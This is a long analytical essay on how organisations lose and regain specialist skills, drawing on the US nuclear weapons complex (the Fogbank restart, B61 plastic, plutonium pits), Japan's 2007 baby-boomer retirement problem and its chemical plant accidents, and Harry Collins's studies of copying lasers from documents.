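Los Alamos could probably publish more about what TITANS students learn than it has. The students hand in homework, and GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005) notes that the course is voluntary, so the laboratory could compare graduates with colleagues who joined the same divisions but did not take it. The comparison would be imperfect because the most motivated people may be the most likely to enroll, but reviewers could at least judge both groups' work without knowing who had taken the course.

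Judging weapon designers is harder without nuclear tests. One substitute is for Los Alamos and Livermore to check each other's work independently, which the Chiles Commission considered essential. This can catch a calculation mistake, but it is less likely to catch a wrong assumption that both laboratories share.

### The Chiles Commission and GAO

The Chiles Commission met more than 1,000 employees in focus groups and received 5,733 replies to a survey. It concluded in March 1999 that the weapons program needed to hire and train a new generation quickly, though it was not in crisis. TITANS and the intern program were still in their pilot phase, and nobody had critically assessed their courses or decided how to measure success. The commission wanted the laboratories to find new ways of judging their training and their designers' competence.

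It also found that the department had no plan for recalling skilled people who had moved to other work, even those at the same site. It recommended a small reserve of former weapons workers, modeled on the military reserves, which pay people to keep up their training and return when needed. Two years later, the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) still reported "deep morale and personnel problems."

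GAO was more reassuring in 2005, judging that the contractors' efforts to recruit and retain workers with critical skills had been "generally effective." About 37 percent of these roughly 10,200 workers were over 51, and the average retirement age was 60. But five sites with suitable records had hired 2,122 of them between 2000 and 2003 and lost 1,094. Turnover was about 4 percent, and few posts were vacant. The sites were planning their staffing sensibly, and most of the 20 managers GAO interviewed believed they had the people they needed.

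That is good evidence about staffing, but two people can replace one expert only if they learn the expert's job, and GAO did not test whether they had. A fully staffed plant could still have a problem like the one the plants had with Fogbank if nobody there had ever made the material.

The laboratories also had less time to prepare replacements than the hiring figures suggest. Human resources managers thought it useful to recruit someone two to three years before an expert retired. But a security clearance took one to two years and learning a critical job took another two to three, for a total of three to five years. Newcomers could not get some of the training they needed until they were cleared. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a later task force under Chiles was still concerned about keeping the remaining talent in the field.

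The laboratories now have more to do because they are working on five weapon modernization programs while the government rebuilds the factories that make the parts. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration drew up a 20-year plan for its scientific and engineering facilities and identified 46 investments. It also asked the contractors how much more they would need to spend on staff. They estimated $1.2 billion a year, or $24 billion over the 20 years, which was more than the agency had expected to add for staff, equipment and buildings combined.

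GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (July 2026) reports that officials considered the estimates unreliable and did not analyze them further. The laboratories had interpreted the request differently, and some included staff in a category that others may have used only for equipment and materials. The true need could therefore be well below $1.2 billion a year, but the agency does not know the actual figure. GAO recommended a full analysis, and the agency has outlined how it plans to respond. The agency will first need to give all the laboratories the same definition of a staffing cost.

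## Could the weapons plants still make what they had stopped making?

In the 2000s the US weapons plants began refurbishing the W76, the warhead on the Navy's Trident II submarine missiles. In 2009 the W76 made up more than half of the deployed US stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*. The refurbishment required Fogbank, a classified material that the plants had stopped making years earlier. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) declines to say what Fogbank is or does.

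### How production ended and restarted

Workers at the Y-12 plant made Fogbank from 1975 until 1989, when they finished the last of the original W76 warheads, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), a page from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, gives NNSA's own account. It dates the decision to end production and dismantle the factory to the early 1990s, before anyone planned to refurbish the W76. Only a pilot plant remained, with a few machines for making small test quantities.

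In 1996 the government began a program to keep old weapons in service for another 20 to 30 years. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that when work on the W76 started in 2000, NNSA recognized a material called Fogbank as one of the greatest risks. The agency had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left.

NNSA therefore planned to build a new factory early enough to allow two years of trial production. In the meantime, staff would practice in the pilot plant, and the laboratories would consider a substitute that was easier to make. It was a sensible plan, but the agency carried out little of it properly:

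- **The factory opened about a year late.** It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The contractor and the agency also disagreed about which safety rules applied. At a late stage NNSA imposed stricter ones, and the contractor had to add equipment that could withstand earthquakes and bad weather. The W76 program manager had no authority to settle the dispute. The delay left one year for trial production.
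- **The pilot plant ran out of money.** Staff used it from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the funds to other weapons. After some money returned in 2004, they learned that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the material, but they did less work than planned.
- **NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000.** The Navy preferred Fogbank because it had a record in nuclear tests, and computer models could not yet show that a substitute would behave in the same way. The agency was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before.

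An earlier refurbishment, of the W87 warhead, had run about two years late and more than $300 million over budget, partly because neglected production lines had to be restarted. In its review of that work, NNSA concluded that assumptions such as "we did it before so we can do it again" were often wrong. The agency may not have written down this lesson by 2000, but it did not go back to the substitute until March 2007, when it was already in trouble.

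That month, NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort, "Code Blue", that gave the material priority at the laboratories and plants, but they could not fix the problems in time. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The Navy had to replace aging parts in its existing warheads while it waited.

### The missing impurity

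The team had rebuilt the process from historical records because most of the original workers were no longer available. The new process made Fogbank purer than the original, and the purer material did not work as the warhead required. Los Alamos described the problem in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, which The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarizes.

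The old purification method had left an impurity in the material, and a later step in production depended on it. Nobody had listed the impurity as an ingredient, tested for it or controlled the amount. The modern method removed more of it. Once investigators understood this, they worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it in a separate step and monitored it.

A bakery would have a similar problem if its dough had always risen with the help of wild yeast in an old wooden trough. The baker could write down every step they knew, and a successor with a clean steel trough would still get flat bread.

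### What the restart cost

GAO put the overrun at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to solving the Fogbank production problems, $23 million to developing the substitute, and $24 million to keeping the Pantex assembly plant on standby in fiscal year 2008.

A figure of $92 million also circulates, but it counts the substitute's $23 million twice, because the $69 million total already includes it. The Washington Examiner article could lead readers to this mistake by describing the $69 million as "additional" spending. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* (2009) notes that a Washington Post story gave $23 million as the cost of the facility, whereas GAO gives it as the cost of the substitute.

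Neither total is the full cost of regaining the ability to make Fogbank. GAO's breakdown excludes the cost of building the factory, which NNSA would have had to pay even if everything had gone well. But less than a third of the $69 million went toward fixing the Fogbank production problem. Keeping Pantex ready for a year cost slightly more, and part of that money was for maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

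### Three explanations

People disagreed about what the delay showed. Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of the Livermore laboratory, saw it as a case of forgetting. "It should not have happened, but it did," he told the Los Angeles Times. An NNSA spokesman replied that the department had not lost its crucial skills. In *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009), a post that took its title from another critic's remark, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected to the newspaper's reading.

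| Source | Why the restart was difficult | What would have helped, if so |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, on lost knowledge | NNSA had few records, and almost all the experts had gone | Better records and an overlap between old and new staff |
| NNSA | Any new production line for a complex material has problems; retirements added to them, but nobody forgot the recipe | More time, or keeping the old factory |
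| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | NNSA managed the program badly; the evidence did not show a lack of expertise | Carrying out the plan of 2000 |

GAO cited the loss of knowledge as one reason Fogbank was risky, but it blamed the overrun and the delay on NNSA's failure to manage that risk.

The dispute also had political stakes. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* says that the Fogbank trouble had been used to argue for designing new warheads because the old ones were becoming too hard to maintain. The disarmament group saw the eventual success as proof that existing programs were good enough. Many arms-control advocates also feared that a loss of expertise could be used to justify resuming nuclear testing, so they had a motive to blame the managers. NNSA, in turn, had a motive to reassure Congress and the Navy. The advocates' arguments still have to be judged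 on the evidence.

### Which explanation does the impurity support?

If the original workers did not know that the impurity mattered, they could not have told anyone or written it down. Y-12 was interviewing experts in the 1990s, but even a complete set of interviews could have missed it. The discovery therefore weakens the idea that good records alone would have prevented the failure.

The original workers might still have helped, even without knowing the cause. According to Los Alamos, the scientists who first developed the process had noted similar production failures. Someone who had dealt with those failures might have recognized the new ones and remembered what the team was doing when the earlier ones stopped. Losing such people probably lengthened the search, though there is no way to tell by how much.

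NNSA's claim that it never lost the recipe is true only in a narrow sense. Its records were good enough to rebuild a process, but that process did not make usable Fogbank. The agency had lost the ability to make the material and had to regain it by experiment. NNSA had been less defensive a few months earlier, in December 2008, when it responded to the audit that it "generally agrees with the report", although it sent further comments in a classified letter.

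NNSA has a better case when it describes the new Fogbank as "as good as, if not better than, the original product," because the new process controls something that the old one did not. But the only evidence the agency has made public is a statement that the material meets its design requirements. The Navy had wanted Fogbank because of its record in nuclear tests, and those tests used material from the old process. Nobody could repeat them with the new material because testing had ended.

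NNSA's assurances also called for some caution. In February 2009 the agency announced that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished W76 into the stockpile. In May a Navy spokesman said that the Navy had received none, and an engineer at Pantex told the Los Angeles Times that the warhead was in pieces there. NNSA replied that a federal council had accepted the design, which technically made the warhead part of the stockpile. It also said that the Fogbank problem was over and that the remaining question concerned the arming system. According to The War Zone, NNSA delivered the last of the refurbished warheads in 2018, which is more convincing than its assurances in 2009.

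The Center's explanation accounts best for the length of the delay. The factory was due to open in March 2005 but opened about a year late. NNSA found the bad batches in March 2007 and was making good material by spring 2008. If the factory had opened on time and the same problem had taken as long to find and fix, the team would have had usable Fogbank by spring 2007, several months before the original deadline. GAO also notes that the delay in opening the factory matched the delay to the program almost exactly.

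But the Center went too far when it wrote that the audit did not show a lack of technical expertise. In the same report, GAO states that NNSA "lacked the knowledge, expertise, and facilities to manufacture Fogbank." The evidence better supports a later post by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which made the milder claim that poor planning and management mattered at least as much. Closing the old factory exposed a gap in what anyone knew about the process, and poor management left too little time to deal with it.

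### What went with the people and what went with the plant

If Y-12 had kept every Fogbank expert but still demolished the factory, the experts would have needed a new building and a process that met modern safety rules, and the purer material might well have surprised them too. If Y-12 had instead kept the old factory running while the experts retired one by one and trained their successors, the successors could have kept making good Fogbank without ever learning about the impurity, as long as the ingredients and the purification stayed the same.

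The old factory would probably have protected against this particular failure better than the old staff, but it would have been expensive to maintain for a product that nobody expected to need. The pilot plant was much cheaper to keep, but it wasn't enough. Staff had worked there for several years before the 2007 failure and had learned a good deal about technique, yet the full-scale batches still went wrong.

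After 30 years without a new manufacturing facility, Y-12 was also out of practice at building one, certifying its staff and getting it through safety reviews. These skills had little to do with Fogbank. A manager ranking experts by how hard they would be to replace would naturally have looked at the people who made the material, but those people could have done little about a dispute over building standards that helped use up a year of the schedule.

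When NNSA refurbished the B61 bomb at about the same time, it tried another way to deal with such a loss. The refurbishment depended on a plastic that the agency no longer made. NNSA planned to reuse the old plastic, but tests showed that it did not work under certain conditions. The agency then spent an extra $11 million on an alternative but could not make one that both held its shape and performed as required.

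NNSA resolved the problem through changes that had little to do with recovering knowledge. The military dropped a 1960s requirement that it no longer needed, which made the original plastic acceptable again. NNSA obtained enough of it by taking apart other B61 bombs leaving the stockpile. The government had also cut the number of bombs that needed refurbishment by about two thirds. GAO points out that the military could have reviewed the requirement before the work began and spared NNSA the search for an alternative.

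Reusing old parts or dropping a requirement is sensible and often cheaper than reviving a process, but salvage works only while there are old weapons to take apart. NNSA finished the bombs on schedule in November 2008 without regaining the ability to make the plastic, so a later program that needed more of it would have faced the same problem.

### Explosives that nobody had made for decades

High explosives are a broader case, because several future weapons will need new supplies of them. A June 2019 GAO audit found that the recipes for some of these materials were poorly documented or that workers had rarely practiced them. In March 2020 Allison Bawden, a GAO director, told Congress that future weapons would need explosives "that NNSA has not produced at scale since 1993", as The War Zone reports. She cited Fogbank as an example of what could go wrong.

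Poor documentation and lack of practice need different remedies. If a recipe is incomplete, someone who used it may be able to fill the gaps if they are interviewed in time. A recipe that looks complete but that nobody has followed for 27 years may depend on an ingredient, machine or supplier that has since changed. Interviews are unlikely to reveal that, so the plant has to make a batch with today's materials and test it.

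Bawden's phrase "at scale" also matters because a laboratory may still be able to make a small sample of an explosive when no plant can make the quantity a weapons program needs. Heat and mixing behave differently in a large vessel, and a full production line needs trained operators on every shift and a reliable supply of ingredients. An inventory of experts could therefore list people who understand a material that no plant can produce in quantity.

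GAO's warning about explosives concerned future programs, and the Fogbank case can't establish how likely those programs are to fail in the same way. It does suggest that NNSA should make trial batches several years before a deadline, when a failure is only an inconvenience, because a failure six months before the deadline can delay a warhead.

### Plutonium cores after Rocky Flats

The weapons complex also had to replace a whole factory for pits, the plutonium cores that form part of the nuclear explosive. Rocky Flats in Colorado made them in quantity until 1989. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which already worked with plutonium, later took on the job. Its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2007) announced that the laboratory was producing "war-reserve" pits, meaning cores for weapons in the stockpile rather than for experiments.

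The gap was therefore about 18 years, even though the United States still had plutonium specialists and a working plutonium laboratory. Keeping specialists at one site preserved a base for starting again, but not Rocky Flats' production lines or its ability to make cores in quantity.

Although Los Alamos made acceptable cores, its plutonium facility shut down in 2013 for more than a year because of problems in following safety rules, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Those rules are meant to prevent a runaway nuclear chain reaction, so a worker must be able to follow them, as well as shape the metal, to do the job to the required standard.

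Contamination incidents continued after the facility reopened, and the federal safety board's reports described at least six between January and June 2018. One in May involved pipefitters, and the board noted that it resembled an incident the previous September, when workers had also been installing piping. A plutonium plant cannot run without people who can install piping safely, but pipefitters would probably not appear on a list of people with unique knowledge of nuclear weapons.

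## What happened to factory skills in Japan after 2007?

The US weapons plants lost capabilities after they stopped production. Japanese manufacturers expected to keep producing, but a large part of their workforce would reach retirement age in the three years from 2007. About 6.9 million people, 5.4 percent of the population, had been born between 1947 and 1949, and most companies retired employees at 60. Retirement waves usually follow a burst of hiring in one industry, but this one came from a baby boom and affected the whole country. It became known as the 2007 problem.

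### The forecast

The term comes from the computer industry. Kubota (2006) traces it to 2003, after a series of failures in Japanese banks' computer systems. One cause of the failures was a shortage of engineers who understood the old software. Engineers who had joined the industry in the late 1960s would start retiring around 2007, and the industry feared that nobody would then be able to maintain the systems they had built. Journalists and officials soon applied the term to factories.

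According to Kubota, a labor ministry survey asked companies whether they had a sense of crisis about 2007, and 54.2 percent of manufacturers said they did not. The Japan Times reported in 2005 that 30.5 percent of manufacturers had voiced "strong concerns" in the survey, a phrase that exaggerates the result. Concern was highest in the chemical industry, at 47.8 percent, and higher in companies with 300 or more employees (41.4 percent) than in smaller ones (about 30 percent).

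A Cabinet Office survey from the same period, quoted in a report on the Finance Ministry's website, offered milder answer choices. In that survey, 50.3 percent of manufacturers expected passing on skills to become somewhat harder, and only 7.6 percent expected it to become considerably harder.

Kubota doubted that the baby boomers' retirement was the real problem. In 2004 Japanese manufacturers employed 1.45 million people aged 55 to 59 and as many aged 50 to 54, who would stay for years after the boomers left. Many of the younger group had probably worked for more than 20 years, long enough to become fully skilled by the estimates he cites. None of the five worried manufacturers he interviewed said the generations differed in skill, although some thought the boomers had broader experience because they had learned the work before computers took over parts of it.

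He was more concerned about the lack of successors. Companies had laid off mid-career workers, replaced permanent staff with temporary workers and cut hiring. The number of high-school graduates going into production jobs had fallen by more than half between 1990 and 2005. Of the manufacturers with a sense of crisis, 64.5 percent said it was hard to find motivated young or mid-career workers. The boomers' departure could do real harm in metal products, which had about 160,000 workers aged 55 to 59 but only about 100,000 aged 45 to 49.

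Kono (2005), in *The Impact of the Baby Boomers' Retirement in Japan*, calculated that retirements would shrink the labor force by 1.78 million between 2004 and 2010. If unemployed people filled every vacancy, their number would fall from 3.13 million to 1.35 million, and the unemployment rate from 4.7 to 2.1 percent. Kono called this calculation very mechanical and expected higher wages to draw more people into work. He also expected a second wave of departures from 2012 to 2014, when the boomers turned 65.

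### What the companies did

Many companies started working to preserve skills before 2007. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had hired heavily during the shipbuilding boom of the early 1970s and then cut recruitment for ten years, so it had few workers in their late thirties and forties. The company made training a company-wide effort after several accidents in 2002, including a fire on a passenger ship under construction (Tanaka, 2005, *Mass Retirement May Lead to Loss of Technical Skills*).

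The company's plant in Sagamihara already had a suitable school. Veterans there gave one-to-one training in machining, engine assembly, welding and vehicle assembly to employees with 9 to 13 years' experience. These trainees knew the basics, so they could learn the finer points in courses of six months or more. But when Tanaka described the school, it had only 12 students, while the company had 13,000 skilled workers.

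Ishikawajima-Harima Heavy Industries (IHI) began by training new recruits at its jet-engine plant in Tanashi. Aircraft work must follow approved procedures, so newcomers had little room to learn by trial and error. From 2001, they spent Wednesday afternoons in a training center, where they practiced seven trades for a total of 72 hours in their first year. The plant also put its more advanced classes on a regular timetable.

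Tanaka reports that the center cut the time workers needed to earn the first certificate in the national skills test from 12 years to eight. An outside examination is better evidence of learning than a count of courses. But the center had been open for less than five years, so nobody who started there as a recruit could yet have taken eight years to qualify. The eight-year figure must either describe workers who started work before it opened or be a projection.

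Other companies brought retirees back. In 2001 Toyota began re-employing skilled workers part-time up to the age of 63, and it set aside a training area where boomers taught younger colleagues. Smaller companies did much the same, but less formally. Kubota describes a bearing maker with about 30 employees that rehired two retirees to work beside younger staff, and told the younger staff to "steal" the veterans' experience and intuition. A refrigeration company with about 700 employees, which had long put veterans and younger workers in the same teams and rehired almost everyone who reached 60, had no sense of crisis about 2007.

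Hitachi introduced a program called e-Meister in 2001 to record factory skills. Staff chose the skills that each manufacturing process needed, filmed them or wrote them down with exact figures, and used the records for teaching. The records also helped designers see which jobs were difficult on the factory floor, and in several cases they changed the design to make the work easier. Such changes reduce a company's need for rare skills, so they may have been as useful as the teaching.

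Kawasaki Heavy Industries' Akashi plant is unusual in having estimated how much of its work written standards could cover. It had standardized 85 percent, which anyone could do after a little training. The other 15 percent, including casting, resin molding, coating and some machining, was difficult to standardize, and young workers still learned it by watching veterans. In 2001 the government started a national project to turn craft skills into software and databases, but Kubota writes that some skills were similarly hard to convert.

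In April 2005, Sumitomo Electric's Osaka works introduced a scheme that gave "Meisters" and experts an honorary title and a duty to teach. The magazine of Japan's metalworkers' unions (2007) interviewed two Meisters together with their successors. Naming a successor lets managers see whether anyone is learning from the expert, which they cannot tell from the title alone.

### How the law spread the departures

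Japan's pension reforms of 1994 and 2000 gradually raised the age at which employees could draw their full state pension from 60 to 65. Someone who retired at 60 would face several years without full income. To close that gap, the government revised the Act on Stabilization of Employment of Elderly Persons in 2004. From April 2006, employers had to provide work up to a minimum age that would rise in stages to 65 by 2013. They could raise their retirement age, abolish it, or keep it and offer continued employment afterward.

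Most companies still retired people at 60, then rehired them or extended their service. Takagi (高木, 2011), in *2007年問題* ("The 2007 Problem"), cites a 2008 survey in which only 11.2 percent of companies had raised their retirement age and 1.7 percent had no retirement age.

Suppose a factory has 30 skilled workers, ten born in each of the three boom years. Without the law, they all leave at 60. With it, four in each group leave at 60, three at 63 and three at 65.

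| | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leaves at 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some stay on | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The factory never loses more than six people in a year, and 18 of the 30 are still there at the end of 2009. Together, those 18 work an extra 72 years. The long-term benefit depends on how the factory uses that time. If a 62-year-old spends his extra years making all the difficult dies alone, the factory loses the ability to make them when he leaves. It may keep that ability if he spends the time supervising a younger die-maker instead.

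Even five extra years would not be enough to train a beginner in some trades. According to a 1996 survey cited by Kubota, learning to make press and molding dies took 11 to 15 years, and learning to hand-scrape the sliding surfaces of machine tools took six to ten. The extension was most useful to companies with mid-career workers who already knew much of the job, but many companies had cut those workers.

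The law deserves only part of the credit for keeping experts at work. *東海地域における「2007年問題」のインパクト〔Ⅰ〕* (Nagoya City University and the Development Bank of Japan, 2006), a study of the industrial region around Nagoya, found that 74 percent of Japanese companies with a retirement age already had a system for re-employing people or extending their service. Takagi argues that companies had always kept indispensable employees, whether or not they had a formal system, and that these employees were usually glad to be asked.

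Companies also remained selective about which veterans they kept. *Mandatory Retirement of Baby Boomers and Human Resource Strategies of Business Firms* (Mitani, 2008) analyzed a survey carried out before the law took effect. Of the companies that expected trouble passing on skills and planned to keep veterans, only 11.8 percent kept everyone who wanted to stay or planned to do so within three years.

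Takagi assumes that managers know which workers they most need to keep. Knowledge loss assessments suggest that managers often misjudge this, so a law that made companies keep more people than they wanted to could have saved some skills by accident. The share of men aged 60 to 64 who were working or looking for work rose from 71 percent in 2004 (Kono) to 76.4 percent in 2008 (Takagi). The law may have contributed, but demand for labor was also strong for much of that period.

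### When the wave arrived

Takagi was interviewing personnel managers about older employees when the press took up the 2007 problem, and asked each of them about it. Hardly any saw it as a concern. Some said it was not a problem at their company and asked how other companies were doing. Around 2007, smaller companies worried more about failing to recruit graduates and experienced workers. In 2011, Takagi concluded that the problem had hardly appeared in any serious form, although some industries and regions had probably felt it.

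Takao Nakazawa (2006), a professor at the University of Hyogo who often visited factories, had already dismissed concern about the retirements as a fuss led by the media. He argued that the retirements were not a natural disaster and that any company careless enough to ignore them would have gone bankrupt long ago. Small companies, he wrote, had long rehired retirees at around 1,500 yen an hour while they trained successors. But if careless companies had already gone bankrupt, his visits to working factories would have missed them, which weakens his evidence.

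Companies also had reasons to welcome the retirements. Nakazawa estimated that an employee close to retirement earned 2.5 to 3 times as much as a new graduate. In the survey that Mitani analyzed, many companies expected the retirements to lower labor costs, while relatively few expected them to affect the transfer of skills. About a third expected no effect because they employed few boomers. Companies worried about skills tended to have more employees aged 55 or over and fewer university graduates, which is consistent with the risk being greatest on the shop floor.

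The survey dates from the winter of 2004–05, so it records what companies expected rather than what happened. Only about 12 percent of the companies that received the questionnaire replied. Takagi's conclusion relies on managers' reports from the time, but a personnel manager may not know that a workshop is scrapping more castings than before. Neither source measured whether the remaining workers could still do the most difficult jobs.

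Keeping veterans on could also hurt other employers. Nakazawa describes a fast-growing water purifier manufacturer in Kitakyushu that had filled its management posts with retirees from large companies. Its president feared that the new law would cut off this supply. The law might now keep expertise at large companies, where it was less scarce.

### The recession of 2008

The labor shortage that Kono forecast for 2010 did not occur, but the reason may have had little to do with retirement. After the financial crisis in the fall of 2008, unemployment rose to a peak instead of falling toward 2.1 percent, as the chart in the full 2026 white paper on manufacturing shows. Factories with fewer orders needed fewer workers, so the crisis could have hidden a shortage even if every boomer had left at 60. Takagi does not consider this explanation in the essay.

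The timing helps somewhat to separate the two. The first boomers turned 60 in 2007, well over a year before the worst of the crisis, and according to Takagi there was more than one job opening per applicant from 2006 to 2008. If losing veterans had been enough to disrupt production at once, the disruption should have appeared then, while factories were busy. Employers instead noticed a shortage of people to hire, which Takagi attributes to the economic upturn. The recession therefore cannot explain why the first retirements passed without noticeable disruption, though it may well explain why no labor shortage followed.

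The recession could also have hidden a slower loss of skill. A workshop running at half capacity can give every difficult job to its one remaining expert, so its managers may not notice how few people can do the work until orders recover. A recession also gives a company a reason to stop hiring, which leaves its veterans with nobody to teach. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare factories that lost similar shares of their orders but different shares of their veterans, and track their defects and delays for several years. The studies described here did not do this.

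### The chemical plant explosions

Between November 2011 and January 2014, four explosions at Japanese chemical plants killed eight people. The boomers were then in their early to middle sixties, when those who had stayed on would be leaving. The government set up a joint inquiry by the fire, labor and industry authorities. Its May 2014 report is the closest thing to official evidence that lost experience had done harm.

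All four accidents happened during unusual operations, such as emergency shutdowns, restarts and maintenance. The inquiry identified three weaknesses that they had in common:

- The companies had not properly assessed the risks of unusual operations, or of changes to equipment and methods.
- Training and the transfer of skills were inadequate. Retirements and automation had left fewer people who had lived through a range of accidents and breakdowns, so workforces had become worse at sensing danger and recognizing abnormal conditions.
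- Departments did not share information well enough, including information about past accidents.

The inquiry listed the boomers' retirement, automation and poor management as background factors, but it did not trace any of the explosions to the departure of a particular person or group.

The High Pressure Gas Safety Institute of Japan (2013) had earlier compared the first three accidents in more detail. One took place at Mitsui Chemicals' Iwakuni-Ohtake plant in April 2012. When another unit failed, an automatic safety system shut down a reactor containing an unstable peroxide and kept it cooling. About an hour later, an operator judged that the temperature was not falling and switched off the safety system without a supervisor's approval. The operators did not notice that this stopped the nitrogen that had been stirring the liquid. Without stirring, the cooling coils in the lower part of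 the tank could not keep the liquid at the top cool, and it grew hotter until the reaction ran out of control. The reactor exploded about an hour and a half after the operator's decision.

An experienced colleague might have known why the safety system had to stay on. But the institute also found that the company knew too little about how the peroxide behaved when heated, and had increased batch sizes in 2011 without adequately checking that this was safe. A veteran on the shift could not have supplied knowledge the company had never obtained, just as interviews could not have revealed the impurity in Fogbank.

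The institute was skeptical of press reports that blamed a decline in technical ability, because they did not specify whose ability had declined, or since when. Its own explanation was poor education. Modern plants run for long periods without stopping, so young operators see few startups and shutdowns and hardly any accidents. An operator could work beside a veteran for ten years without seeing a reaction start to go wrong. Companies had also taught their successes but not their failures or the reasons behind their procedures.

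The companies had also overestimated how well they were passing on knowledge and skills. The institute reported this overconfidence at Tosoh, whose vinyl chloride plant exploded in November 2011. This is a reason to be cautious about the reassuring answers Takagi and Nakazawa heard from managers elsewhere, who were also judging their own companies.

Accidents at Japan's petrochemical complexes had been increasing since 1994, when the baby boomers were in their mid-forties, so retirement alone doesn't fully explain the rise. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency (2015) counted 253 accidents in 2014, the most on record excluding those caused by earthquakes and tsunamis. It attributed about half to physical causes such as corrosion and about 40 percent to human ones such as inadequate checks. The 2014 inquiry acknowledged that companies may also have become more willing to report small accidents.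 Injuries from chemical fires and explosions had been falling for ten years.

The inquiries therefore support the limited conclusion that a shortage of people who had dealt with breakdowns probably made rare emergencies more dangerous, and that retirements added to this shortage. A company could lose this experience without affecting its ordinary output, which may be why so few managers noticed a problem in 2007.

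### Twenty years of keeping people on

The prediction that Japan would suddenly lose factory skills around 2007 was overstated, but companies had not necessarily solved the underlying problem. *2026年版 ものづくり白書* (Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, 2026), the ministry's summary of the government's annual white paper on manufacturing, reports a survey of how companies pass on skills. The most common method, used by 54.8 percent, was to keep older employees on through re-employment or extended service.

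That answer covers both companies where a 67-year-old teaches every day and companies where he does the work because nobody else can. The survey counts the companies that use the method, so it doesn't show how many younger workers can now do the job without help.

Many companies appear to have postponed the problem. Between 2002 and 2025, the number of people aged 65 or over in manufacturing rose from 580,000 to 850,000, while the number aged 34 or under fell from 3.84 million to 2.58 million. Part of the increase was inevitable, because the baby boomers are a large generation and had all passed 65 by 2025. People aged 65 or over also make up a smaller share of the workforce in manufacturing (8.2 percent) than in the economy as a whole (13.8 percent). But in 2025 manufacturing had about three workers aged 34 or under for every one aged 65 or over, down from more than six in 2002.

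Among manufacturing sites that reported problems with training, 62.8 percent lacked people to teach and 54.4 percent said workers left after being trained. Keeping veterans on can ease the shortage of teachers if managers give them time to teach, which 45.4 percent of these sites said they lacked, but it does not stop trained workers from leaving. Takagi had also heard that promising successors often quit, and thought this sometimes mattered more than the retirements.

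Sanfu Seimitsu, a metalworking company in Yamagata, counts teaching in its veterans' performance reviews and rewards younger workers for learning to do more jobs. It also pays an allowance to those who pass the national skills test, which gives the company an outside check on what they have learned. At Kiryu Meiji, a maker of precision parts in Gunma, veterans designed a course on the whole production process because young workers saw only their own part of it. The ministry presents both companies as examples of good practice, but its summary gives no pass rates or other results for either.

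## Can people rebuild a technology from its documents?

Japanese manufacturers could rehire their newly retired veterans, but engineers who revive a technology after 40 years may have only its documents and a few surviving machines. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied how much documents could help people build a laser whose inventors were still at work.

### Copying a laser

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser is a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. An electric discharge has to energize the gas evenly, but at that pressure the current tends to jump across in a single arc. A Canadian defense laboratory avoided the arc by sending very short pulses across the gas rather than along the beam, and announced the laser in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

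Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building a TEA laser spread to seven British laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several groups had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one that already had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with it. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

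Some authors left things out on purpose because their laboratories were competing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Scientists also answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more. An employer's own archive should have fewer deliberate omissions, since its authors are writing for successors rather than rivals.

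Other omissions were unintentional. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes how people installed a laser's capacitor, a part that stores electric charge. The circuit diagram showed a wire joining it to the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. People working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. Those who had visited another laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

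Instructions could also be too strict. One British laboratory received equations for the curved shape of the laser's electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it could not do. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminum banister rail. Collins estimated that sharing this information could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The people who supplied the equations did not know the true tolerance, so they could not have written it down.

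Collins's study is better evidence that personal contact saved time than that documents could never be enough. His physicists could telephone a colleague who had already built the laser, so they had little reason to spend another year puzzling over an article. Collins also chose a new, experimental field partly because tacit knowledge was easy to see there, and he did not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from documents.

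More detailed documents might also have helped. One later article included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory that set out to follow it still telephoned the authors first, then decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminum.

Established fields have similar difficulties. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, which Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat. The Russians hung the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, and the exact technique was too subtle to describe. The Western measurements succeeded only after physicists from Glasgow and Moscow had visited each other's laboratories. Even so, Collins thought a small addition to published reports would make experiments easier to repeat.

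### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

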